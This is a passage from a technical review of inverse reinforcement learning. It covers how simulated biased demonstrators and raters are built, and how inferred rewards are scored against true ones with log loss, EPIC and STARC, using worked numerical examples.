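In Giles and Chan's simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and another usually leads to a banana. A new demonstrator chooses at random. If it gets an apple, likes it and raises its estimate for that action from 0 to 1, it will repeat the action with 73% probability when $\beta = 1$. Its later behaviour therefore depends on the outcomes it has experienced as well as on its reward function. A single policy $d(\theta)$ can't describe it, but the experimenter still knows the rule by which its policy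 changes.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build drivers that overlook things. The driver crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100. Hitting a traffic cone costs 10, hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the trip, and on ice the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. Before setting off, the driver selects a set $C$ of objects to attend to, and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of selecting $C$ is proportional to

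$$\exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, $|C|$ charges one point for each object attended to, and $H_\lambda$ is the bias. (This $\lambda$ is a set of weights on kinds of object and has nothing to do with Giles and Chan's.)

The optimal driver avoids both patches of ice on the grid. With a weight of −10 on ice, the driver goes over the first patch but avoids the second. With a weight of −100, it drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three such weights and recorded 125 trips by each. They kept the reward function fixed and tried to recover the weights. This is the reverse of reward inference, but the same drivers could be used for either.

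This model is more principled than deleting objects at random, because the driver tends to overlook things that matter little. But the driver chooses what to overlook based on how much missing it would actually matter, whereas a person who fails to notice a patch of ice usually hasn't calculated beforehand how dangerous that would be.

### Raters that err in set ways

When a learner infers rewards from comparisons between clips, the demonstrator is a rater. Many simulated raters follow a design by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from such comparisons. Given two clips, the rater goes through these steps:

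1. If the total reward of each clip is below a threshold, skip the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, answer that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise, pick a clip using the Boltzmann formula, multiplying the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$ so that later steps count more.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, give the opposite answer.

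Lee and colleagues define a perfect rater and five others that each differ from it in one respect. One has $\beta = 1$, one has $\gamma = 0.9$ and one makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The fourth has a positive threshold for skipping, and the fifth has a positive threshold for calling the clips equal.

The Boltzmann rater makes fewer errors as the reward gap between two clips grows, while the mistake-prone rater picks the worse clip 10% of the time regardless of the gap. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann rater picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the gap is one point and 0.2% of the time when it is six points.

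Later papers extend this design. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to raters who label single clips good or bad, and picks one of the five error types at random for each label. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every comparison. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater its own $\beta$, which can be negative. A rater with $\beta = -1$ prefers the worse clip. Its answers match those of an honest rater with the opposite reward function, but the experimenter knows which rater gave them.

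Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that most earlier simulations make errors equally likely whatever the rater is looking at. Some of their simulated raters err more often when two clips look alike, and others when the clips differ in how hard a robot's joints are working, which can make movements look unstable. They test error rates from 10% to 40%.

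Another of their designs reverses the answers to the comparisons that are closest under the learner's current estimate of the rewards, rather than under the true rewards. This makes the test demanding, but the simulated rater is a less realistic model of a person. Its mistakes change as the learner's estimate changes, and it is always wrong on the selected pairs, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would be right about half the time.

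Papers sometimes use the same name for opposite errors. Lee and colleagues call a rater *myopic* if it gives more weight to the end of a clip. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, call that rater *amnesic* and use "myopic" for one that gives the end less weight. With a factor of 0.9 and the 50-step clips that Kim and colleagues use, the last seven steps carry over half of the total weight. A reader comparing results for "myopic" raters therefore needs to check the formula.

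### How realistic are the formulas?

Chan and colleagues modified the Bellman equation systematically to get good coverage of the many ways people can be irrational. Their set of biases therefore covers the parts of the equation better than it covers human psychology. It includes biases that fit neatly into one part of the equation, whether or not they are common or important in people, but may leave out biases that depend on context. Shah and colleagues had this problem with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think that events are more likely if they come to mind easily. They saw no obvious way to translate it to a grid, where nothing is more memorable than anything else, so they instead used overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, which exaggerate or understate the chance of the most likely next state.

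A well-established psychological finding can often be described by several formulas that predict different behaviour. For example, *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) represents changes of mind without a hyperbolic curve, by multiplying any cost that falls in the present by a factor $b$. Suppose $b = 2$ and a chore costs 3 today or 5 tomorrow. Doing it today feels like a cost of 6, which is more than 5, so the person puts it off. If the same choice were a week away, they would compare 3 with 5 and plan to do the chore on the earlier day. In this model, impatience applies only to the present, whereas a hyperbolic discounter also cares somewhat more about tomorrow than about the day after. The paper also reports extensive evidence of both naive and sophisticated reasoning, in different contexts, so the psychological evidence does not determine which of these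 two planners to program.

Boltzmann rationality comes in two versions. Chan and colleagues' demonstrator allows for its own future mistakes when it values an action, while Shah and colleagues' demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect. The first would therefore tend to stay farther from the edge of a cliff than the second. Giles and Chan note that the equation for the first version may have more than one solution. If so, the reward function and $\beta$ do not fully determine the demonstrator's behavior, and the experimenter also has to record which solution the program found.

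Simulated demonstrators are implausibly competent in every respect but one. A demonstrator with a lower discount factor knows every transition probability and solves its equation almost exactly. Beth predicts her own future choices without error. Isolating a bias makes the comparison clean, but someone who is short-sighted about deadlines may also be forgetful and too hopeful, and these faults could reinforce or partly cancel each other. For example, a pessimistic forecast might make up for a late start.

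Experimenters can combine biases, as Evans and colleagues do with noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, but the formulas for the separate biases do not determine how they should interact. In Lee and colleagues' design, for example, the discount factor applies only when the rater chooses between clips. A rater with all the faults therefore gives less weight to the beginning of a clip when picking the better one, but weights the whole clip equally when deciding whether to skip the question or call the clips equal.

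## How is an inferred reward scored against the true one?

An experiment with a simulated demonstrator involves two planners, the one that produced the behaviour and the one the learner assumes. A *crossed design* varies both. For example, a learner might interpret a patient demonstrator and a short-sighted one, treating each first as patient and then as short-sighted. Comparing the two interpretations of the same demonstrator shows how much the wrong assumption worsens the inferred reward. Comparing the two correct interpretations shows which demonstrator's behaviour carries more information about the reward. If an experimenter only ran a learner that assumes patience on a short-sighted demonstrator, a bad result could come from either the wrong assumption or uninformative behaviour.

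Chan and colleagues use this design with two reference points. One is the score of a learner with the correct planner, since no learner can do better on average from the same behaviour. The other is the score of the prior, since a learner that scores worse than that would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

Errors can also come from the computation, since a learner that assumes the right planner may still search badly for the reward that fits. To separate these errors from the effect of bias, Chan and colleagues apply Bayes' rule exactly in their small environments, which have at most 64 possible reward functions. In their driving simulation they could only approximate the result from samples, so some of the error there may come from the approximation.

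Shah and colleagues' learner used a neural network as its planner, so it could not plan exactly. They therefore gave every learner the same network, trained in some conditions on the biased demonstrator's behaviour and in others on the behaviour of an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner, and found that for an optimal demonstrator the network alone lost 11 or 12 percentage points of the achievable reward. Without that check, readers could easily have blamed the loss on bias. The shared network is still an imperfect control, because some planners may be easier for a network to imitate than others.

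### Log loss

Chan and colleagues' main score is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward parameter. They average it over the possible true parameters and the demonstrations that each one produces:

$$\text{log loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta^*,\; \xi \sim d(\theta^*)}\big[-\log P(\theta^* \mid \xi)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a learner that is certain of the true reward function scores 0, one that gives it a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it a 1% chance scores 4.6. The prior over 64 equally likely reward functions scores 4.16.

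If the learner assumes the correct planner, its average log loss equals the uncertainty that remains after seeing the behaviour, $H(\theta) - I(\theta;\xi)$. The entropy $H(\theta)$ is the uncertainty in the prior, and the mutual information $I(\theta;\xi)$ is how much the behaviour reduces it on average. Mutual information is never negative, so this learner never does worse than the prior on average. If the learner assumes the wrong planner, its average loss is higher by the average divergence between the correct posterior and its own, which has no upper limit.

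### A worked example: 2 now or θ later

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a near option that pays 2 now and a far option that pays $\theta$ two steps later. The true $\theta$ is 1 or 4 with equal probability. The demonstrator chooses Boltzmann-rationally with $\beta = 1$, so it picks the far option with probability $1/(1+e^{2-v})$, where $v$ is the value it places on that option. A patient demonstrator ($\gamma = 1$) values the far option at $\theta$, while a myopic one ($\gamma = 0.5$) halves the value for each step of delay and values it at $\theta/4$.

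| Demonstrator | Value of far option if θ = 1 | Picks far | Value of far option if θ = 4 | Picks far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 27% | 4 | 88% |
| Myopic | 0.25 | 15% | 1 | 27% |

The learner sees one choice and applies Bayes' rule. If it assumes patience and sees the near option chosen, the probability that $\theta = 1$ is $0.73/(0.73+0.12) = 0.86$. The other posteriors follow in the same way:

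| Learner assumes | After near: θ = 1 / θ = 4 | After far: θ = 1 / θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.77 |
| Myopic | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.36 / 0.64 |

A learner that assumes myopia draws weaker conclusions because both kinds of myopic demonstrator usually take the near option.

Suppose the demonstrator is myopic but the learner assumes patience. If $\theta = 4$, the demonstrator picks the near option 73% of the time, and the learner then gives the truth a probability of 0.14, for a loss of 1.96. The other 27% of the time, the loss is 0.27, so the average loss is 1.51. If $\theta = 1$, the same calculation gives an average loss of 0.34. The expected log loss is the mean of these two averages, 0.93.

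| Demonstrator | Learner assumes | Loss if θ = 1 | Loss if θ = 4 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Patient | Myopic | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Myopic | Myopic | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Myopic | Patient | 0.34 | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| Either | No inference (prior) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A learner that assumes a myopic demonstrator is patient does worse than one that ignores the demonstrator's choice and keeps its prior. A learner that assumes a patient demonstrator is myopic does worse than one with the correct assumption, but still better than the prior.

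The choices alone could not have revealed the harmful mistake, because a myopic demonstrator with $\theta = 4$ and a patient one with $\theta = 1$ both pick the far option 27% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes patience and settles on $\theta = 1$ will therefore predict the myopic demonstrator's future choices as well as possible. More data makes its estimate of $\theta$ worse. After ten choices, its expected log loss on the true $\theta$ is about 5.0, while the correct learner's has fallen to 0.59. The experimenter can see that the mistaken learner did worse than no inference only because they set $\theta$ themselves.

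The table also shows why a test needs more than one true reward. If the experimenter had tried only $\theta = 1$, the mistaken learner would have looked better than the correct one, with a loss of 0.34 against 0.68, because it favors $\theta = 1$ more strongly than the evidence justifies, and in that case $\theta = 1$ is true.

Log loss has its own blind spots. It looks only at the probability of the exact truth, so a learner that puts the rest of its probability on a nearly identical reward function scores the same as one that puts it on the opposite. It can also give credit for distinctions of little practical use. On Chan and colleagues' grid of ice and holes, an unbiased demonstrator behaves the same way whether the two goals are worth 1 each or 4 each, but a slightly noisy one does not, because it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A learner that tells these rewards apart gets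 a lower log loss, although the best plan on that grid is the same for both. (On a grid with different risks it might not be, since the penalty for falling into a hole stays at 10.)

### Scoring a single estimate

Log loss requires a probability for every candidate, but many learners output only one estimate, $\hat\theta$. Hong and colleagues score such a learner by the squared distance $\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$. They avoid scoring by performance because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large drop in performance.

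Scoring only the learner's single best estimate ignores its confidence. In the worked example, the most likely value after one choice is 1 if the demonstrator took the near option and 4 if it took the far one, whichever planner the learner assumes. On the myopic demonstrator, both learners are therefore wrong 44% of the time and have the same average squared error of 4.0. These scores don't distinguish the correct model from the harmful one, at least until the learner has seen more choices.

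Distance also depends on units. Weights of (10, 20) are far from weights of (1, 2), but an optimal planner does the same thing with both. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are very close together, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the parameters can change the reward function a lot, and suggest that later work use better measures of similarity.

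*Cosine similarity* removes the problem of units by comparing only the directions of the two lists of weights:

$$\cos(\hat\theta,\theta^*) = \frac{\hat\theta \cdot \theta^*}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for the weights (1, 2) and (10, 20), and −1 for a reward function and its negative. However, it treats errors in all weights equally, even if one feature hardly varies and another determines survival. It would be useless in the worked example, because any two positive values of a single parameter have a cosine similarity of 1. Higher similarity also doesn't always mean better performance. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, the learner recovered one demonstrator's weights almost perfectly by this measure, but the reward inferred from a different demonstrator led to the best driving.

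### Scoring what the inferred reward is good for

The most practical test is to plan with the inferred reward and add up the *true* reward that the plan earns. Shah and colleagues report this as a percentage of the maximum. They plan optimally, without the demonstrator's bias, because an assistant should pursue what the demonstrator wants without repeating its mistakes.

In the worked example, an assistant that knew $\theta$ would earn 2 or 4, or 3 on average. An assistant that doesn't know $\theta$ might take the far option whenever its average estimate of $\theta$ is above 2. With no inference, its estimate is 2.5, so it always takes the far option and earns 2.50 on average. If it correctly interprets a patient demonstrator, it earns 2.75. If it mistakes a myopic demonstrator for a patient one, it earns 2.19, less than with no inference, so this score also shows that the mistake does harm.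 In the other two cases, the assistant assumes myopia and earns 2.50, the same as with no inference, because one choice never makes it confident enough to take the near option. Its return therefore doesn't reflect what it has learned.

An assistant can also earn a high return when the inferred reward has large errors. Shah and colleagues used grids with seven rewarded squares, where an assistant could do nearly as well as possible by finding the best square and staying there, even if it was wrong about the other six. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that reverses B and C. The assistant earns the maximum return by going to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option. Return can also be low when the inferred reward is right, if the program that uses it plans poorly.

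Gleave and colleagues used a maze to test two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy together. The resulting policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. But when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the two inferred rewards, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7, so the original policies had performed well despite poor reward functions.

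### When different rewards should count as the same

To compare reward functions directly, one first has to decide which differences matter. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Nor does *potential shaping*, which assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and pays the change in that number at every step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

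Suppose a student gets a reward of 10 for submitting a ten-page paper and nothing for writing it. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let $\Phi$ be the number of pages in the current draft, dropping to 0 when the student submits or gives up. The student then gets a shaped reward of 1 for each page and 0 for submitting, because the drop in $\Phi$ from 10 to 0 cancels the 10 for submission. A student who gives up after four pages loses 4. The total is 10 for a submitted paper and 0 for an abandoned one, as it was without shaping, so shaping changes only the timing of the reward.

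Scoring rewards by comparing them step by step can be badly misleading. The original reward is 0 for each of the ten pages and 10 for the submission, while the shaped reward is 1 for each page and 0 for the submission. Their correlation is −1, which wrongly suggests that the two students want opposite things.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Gleave and colleagues report that any other additive change alters the best policies in at least one environment. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if the task never ends, but can change them if the demonstrator can choose when it ends. In the delivery-van study, a constant determined whether the van arrived or drove around indefinitely.

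These equivalences hold for an optimal planner with the right discount factor, but biased demonstrators don't plan optimally. A student who cares only about today's reward will write under the shaped reward but not under the original. A biased demonstrator can therefore behave differently under reward functions that an assistant can safely treat as the same. Scale can also matter, for example if the assistant has to weigh the student's wishes against a co-author's.

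More reward functions count as equal if the environment is fixed. Suppose a journal accepts half of all papers. Submitting is then worth 5 on average if the reward is 10 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and also if the reward is 5 for either outcome. If the journal starts accepting 90%, submitting is worth 9 under the first reward function and still 5 under the second. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, a reward function need not be exactly right to compare policies correctly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses different distances between reward functions for different purposes. A distance that concerns only the best policy treats a reward function and its multiple as the same, while a distance for comparing policies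 ignores rewards that no policy can reach.

### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores both scale and potential shaping. It first puts each reward function in a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are drawn at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and adds the discounted average for leaving the next one. Shaping changes these averages by an amount that cancels its effect, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite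 ones.

In one small grid, two reward functions led to the same best route, which passed a cliff. A test of returns on that grid would have shown no difference between them, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. The difference would matter if the floor became slippery, because only one of the reward functions made it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from the edge.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an optimal planner can lose by using the inferred reward function. But the limit is loose, at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the rewards when $\gamma = 0.99$. It also depends on measuring the distance on transitions that cover the places where the planner will go. The researchers demonstrated this with a "mirage" reward function that matched the true one except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward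 was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on an expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on it scored −30.4. An experimenter who scores an inferred reward only where the demonstrator went could also underestimate its distance from the true one, especially if the demonstrator's bias keeps it away from important states.

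*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC pairs states at random, including pairs that no action connects, and that an inferred reward function may give meaningless values for transitions unlike any in its training data. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, which uses the environment's transition probabilities to reduce this problem.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also take the environment into account. They remove scale and shaping, and they treat the two journal rewards as equal as long as the acceptance rate is fixed. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$ and replace each reward by how much better the action is than following $\pi$:

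$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

Dividing the result by its overall size removes the scale. The distance between the two reward functions is then an ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. It is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank *all* policies in the same order, so agreeing only on the best policy is not enough.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss in the given environment. They measure that loss as a share of the gap in reward between the best and worst policies, whereas EPIC's guarantee compares the loss with the size of the rewards. If a student gets 100 a day whatever they do and 1 more for finishing a paper, losing that 1 looks trivial by EPIC's guarantee, even though it is the only reward the student can influence. Gleave and colleagues note,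 however, that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference.

Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the true loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC's lead is modest, and details of the calculation can matter more. Changing how they measured size and distance reduced the correlation for one EPIC variant to 0.052. Estimates become less reliable in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four reward functions in the expected order of distance from the true reward.

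### What researchers report now

Recent papers often use simpler scores. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the correlation between the true and inferred rewards, in both value and rank, on the same sample of states and actions. Shaping can change these correlations, but rescaling a reward or adding a constant doesn't. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses correlation, but calculates it separately for states that a task visits and states it doesn't, which would help to expose a mirage.

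Other papers discount errors that behaviour cannot reveal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights errors in the parameters by how sharply the fit to the data worsens as each parameter changes, so an error that barely affects the fit counts for little. This is a fair way to judge how well a learner uses its data, but too lenient for judging an assistant, since the worked example shows that a wrong $\theta$ can fit the choices perfectly.

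Several papers combine a direct comparison with a performance test. *IR$^3$* (2026) infers the reward function behind a trained language model and then trains a new model on it, because an inferred reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it most affects training. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately reports the reward's error in the environment where it was inferred and the loss in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the largest loss across a set of environments, so a learner can't make up for failing in one by doing well in the others.

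The main studies of biased demonstrators score inferred rewards differently. Chan and colleagues rely mostly on log loss, Shah and colleagues on the percentage of achievable reward, and Hong and colleagues on squared distance. A bias may therefore look harmless in one study and harmful in another, even if the learners made the same mistake.

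## What does a known or mistaken bias do to the inference?

Chan and colleagues used their crossed design to measure how much a wrong assumption about the demonstrator harms inference, and how much a learner with the right assumption can infer from a biased demonstrator. A learner that mistook a systematic bias for random noise sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But a learner that knew the bias could learn more from some biased demonstrators than from a rational one. Later work mostly supports both findings, although the second is easy to overstate.

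### Three environments

The first environment was the set of 20 small random MDPs with 64 possible reward functions, where the learner saw demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 steps.

The second was the five-by-five grid of ice and holes. A demonstrator on the ice moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole subtracts 10 from the reward. Two cells each give a reward between 0 and 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions.

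In the third, a car tries to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are driving, while staying close to a target speed. The four possible reward functions differ only in their weight on speed.

A learner that kept its prior would have a log loss of 4.16 in the random MDPs, 3.22 on the grid and 1.39 in the driving task.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

For each biased demonstrator in the random MDPs, Chan and colleagues compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$. The wrong assumption made inference much worse, and this effect was far larger than the differences in inference between biases when the learner knew them. Misspecification also greatly worsened inference in the driving task.

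For example, a demonstrator in the grid that plans at most four steps ahead starts near a small reward at the bottom. A larger reward at the top is more than four steps away, so it doesn't affect the demonstrator's plan, and the demonstrator heads for the bottom. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this as a choice between the two rewards and infers that the bottom one cannot be much smaller than the top one.

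As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the top reward is 4 and the bottom one is 1, and treat the trip as a single choice between them, ignoring slips and discounting. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ would pick the smaller reward with probability $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. After one such trip, the learner's log loss is over 30, about ten times that of the prior.

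Much of this damage comes from the high $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues prove that as the assumed $\beta$ rises, the learner becomes more confident, and the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially whenever the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice. If the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward function is among the best fits whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. They therefore recommend guessing $\beta$ too low rather than too high.

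The earlier choice between 2 now and $\theta$ later shows the same effect. The learner that mistook a myopic demonstrator for a patient one had an expected log loss of 0.93 when it assumed $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, the loss would be about 8. If an experimenter instead fits $\beta$ to this demonstrator's choices at known $\theta$ values of 1 and 4, the best value is zero, because a patient demonstrator would usually take the far option at $\theta = 4$ and the myopic one usually doesn't. A learner with $\beta = 0$ ignores the choices and keeps its prior, at a loss of 0.69. So fitting $\beta$ keeps the mistake from making the loss worse than the prior's, but the learner then can't infer $\theta$ from any number of choices.

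Ghosal and colleagues tested this remedy on three of Chan and colleagues' biases: short-sightedness, the extremal bias and optimism. They fitted $\beta$ on four known reward functions, then had the learner infer an unknown one from five more pieces of feedback. They scored the result by how much true reward an assistant would lose by acting on it. When the learner used demonstrations, the fitted $\beta$ did better than the default of 1 for short-sighted and extremal demonstrators but not for optimistic ones. The fitted learner often still did much worse than one given the true planner. When the discount factor was as low as 0.1, or the optimism or pessimism was very strong, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour about equally well (or badly) under every reward function they tried, so the learner could not identify the true one. Chan and colleagues' results with a fixed $\beta$ of 10 therefore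 probably overstate how badly a well-calibrated noise model would do, but calibrating $\beta$ does not make up for using the wrong kind of model.

Giles and Chan found an effect that looked milder with demonstrators that were still learning how their environment worked. On a similar grid with 25 possible reward functions, the true one had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 runs, its probability was still barely above 4% for a learner that wrongly assumed the demonstrator's policy was fixed, and for one that wrongly assumed a fixed policy was changing.

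The choice of score may explain why these learners seem to have wasted the evidence without being misled by it. Giles and Chan averaged the probability given to the true reward function, which penalises confident errors much less than log loss does. A learner that gives the true reward function a probability of 50% one time in ten and 0.01% the rest of the time averages 5%, slightly better than the prior, but its log loss is 8.4, far worse than the prior's 3.2.

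The wrong assumption did the most harm in the earliest runs, before the demonstrator had settled on a stable policy. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording their demonstrations.

### Getting the type right and the degree wrong

No one is likely to know exactly how short-sighted a person is, so Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree. In many cases these did much better than the learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Learners that got the type slightly wrong, assuming a low discount factor when the demonstrator had a short planning horizon or the reverse, also did significantly better than the Boltzmann learner.

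Giles and Chan's results support the same conclusion. Their demonstrators differed in $\lambda$, which sets how much a demonstrator learns from the rewards it later receives and how much from its own estimates. When the demonstrator's $\lambda$ was 0.5, the learner gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, whichever value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8 it assumed.

This is encouraging, but beating the Boltzmann assumption means little if that assumption can be worse than no inference. In the choice between 2 now and $\theta$ later, suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.7. The learner's expected log loss is 0.70, which is much better than the 0.93 it would get by assuming patience, but no better than the prior. A rough model of the bias can therefore avoid serious harm and still be too rough to learn anything from. Chan and colleagues acknowledge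 that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

### How a biased demonstrator can reveal more

When the learner knew the planner exactly and had enough data, every bias except loss aversion made the demonstrator more informative than a rational one for at least one degree of the bias. The differences were largest with 30-step demonstrations. Optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ gave the lowest log loss, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ and Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$.

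The name "illusion of control" is misleading here. With $n = 0.1$, a demonstrator treats an outcome with a 90% chance as if it had a 55% chance, so it underestimates how reliably its actions work. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who overestimate their control.

Biases can help because a rational demonstrator often does the same thing under many different reward functions. On the grid, it goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the reward in the other cell is 1 or 0. A demonstrator with a horizon of five steps goes to the other cell if the reward there is 1 but not if it is 0, so its route reveals something about the smaller reward. In another position, the rational demonstrator steps away from a hole whichever cell has the larger reward. An optimistic one takes the risk and heads up or down, towards the larger reward.

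Chan and colleagues express this using the mutual information between the reward parameter and the demonstrator's policy:

$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

This quantity is calculated for a learner who knows the whole policy, whereas the mutual information behind the log loss is calculated for one who sees a single demonstration. It is therefore the most that any learner could learn about $\theta$, on average, from watching this demonstrator. If the planner returns the same policy for every $\theta$, the quantity is zero and the learner can't learn anything about $\theta$ by watching.

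Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that in some environments a rational demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward while another deterministic demonstrator reveals it completely. Suppose there are three states with two actions in each, which allows eight deterministic policies. One action always gives a reward of $\theta$, a whole number from 1 to 8, and the other gives none. A rational demonstrator always takes the rewarded action, so its policy is the same for every $\theta$. If the eight policies are numbered and another demonstrator follows policy number $\theta$, a learner that knows the numbering can read off $\theta$ from the policy. This proves that rational behaviour is not always the most informative, but nobody has a bias like that, and Chan and colleagues themselves call the example contrived.

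Proposition 2 replaces the contrived planner with Boltzmann rationality. There is one state with two actions. The first gives a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the second gives zero. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational one takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so its policy determines $\theta$ exactly.

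However, the learner observes only the demonstrator's choices, not the policy, so it would have to estimate the probability from how often the demonstrator slips. With $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator with $\theta = 5$ slips about seven times in a thousand choices, and one with $\theta = 6$ slips two or three times. The learner could in principle tell the two apart, but it may need a very long demonstration.

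### Does the extra information matter?

In the example behind Proposition 2, knowing $\theta$ is of no use because the first action is best for every $\theta$, and a larger $\theta$ only changes the scale of the reward. If the second finding were always of this kind, learners could improve their log loss by inferring something an assistant could safely ignore.

Chan and colleagues answer this in an appendix with an example in which the scale does matter once the environment changes. In the original environment, one action gives a reward of $\theta$ and the other gives $-1$, so a rational demonstrator always takes the first and reveals nothing about $\theta$. In the changed environment, the first action gives 0 and the second is a gamble. In one version, the gamble gives $\theta$ with probability 2/7 and $-1$ otherwise. Its expected reward is $(2\theta - 5)/7$, so it is worth taking if $\theta$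 is 3 or more but not if it is 2 or less. Chan and colleagues vary the odds to create a set of environments, and an assistant must know $\theta$ exactly to do well in all of them. It could have learned $\theta$ by watching a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the original environment.

This works because the learner can compare $\theta$ with the fixed cost of 1. The random MDPs have no such fixed reward, so multiplying all three unknown rewards by the same positive number would never change the best plan. But few of the 64 reward functions can differ only in scale. If the four possible values were 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, a learner that had identified everything except the scale would have an average log loss of 0.36, compared with 4.16 for the prior. Scale could then account for at most 0.36 of the difference in log loss between two demonstrators.

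Noise can also reveal how much better one option is than another, which often does change the best plan. Suppose one student values finishing early, on the day and late at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 10, 1 and 0. As in the earlier example, the first should take the safe topic and the second the risky one. If they never made mistakes, they would make the same choice between any two of these outcomes. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, the first student prefers finishing early to finishing on the day only 73% of the time, and the second more than 99.9% of the time. The first student's inconsistency shows that the two outcomes are close in value to that student.

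Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by partial return and never make mistakes, there are environments in which no number of comparisons is enough to recover the best policies. By contrast, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that unlimited Boltzmann-rational comparisons determine the best policy, provided the person can see everything that happens in the clips.

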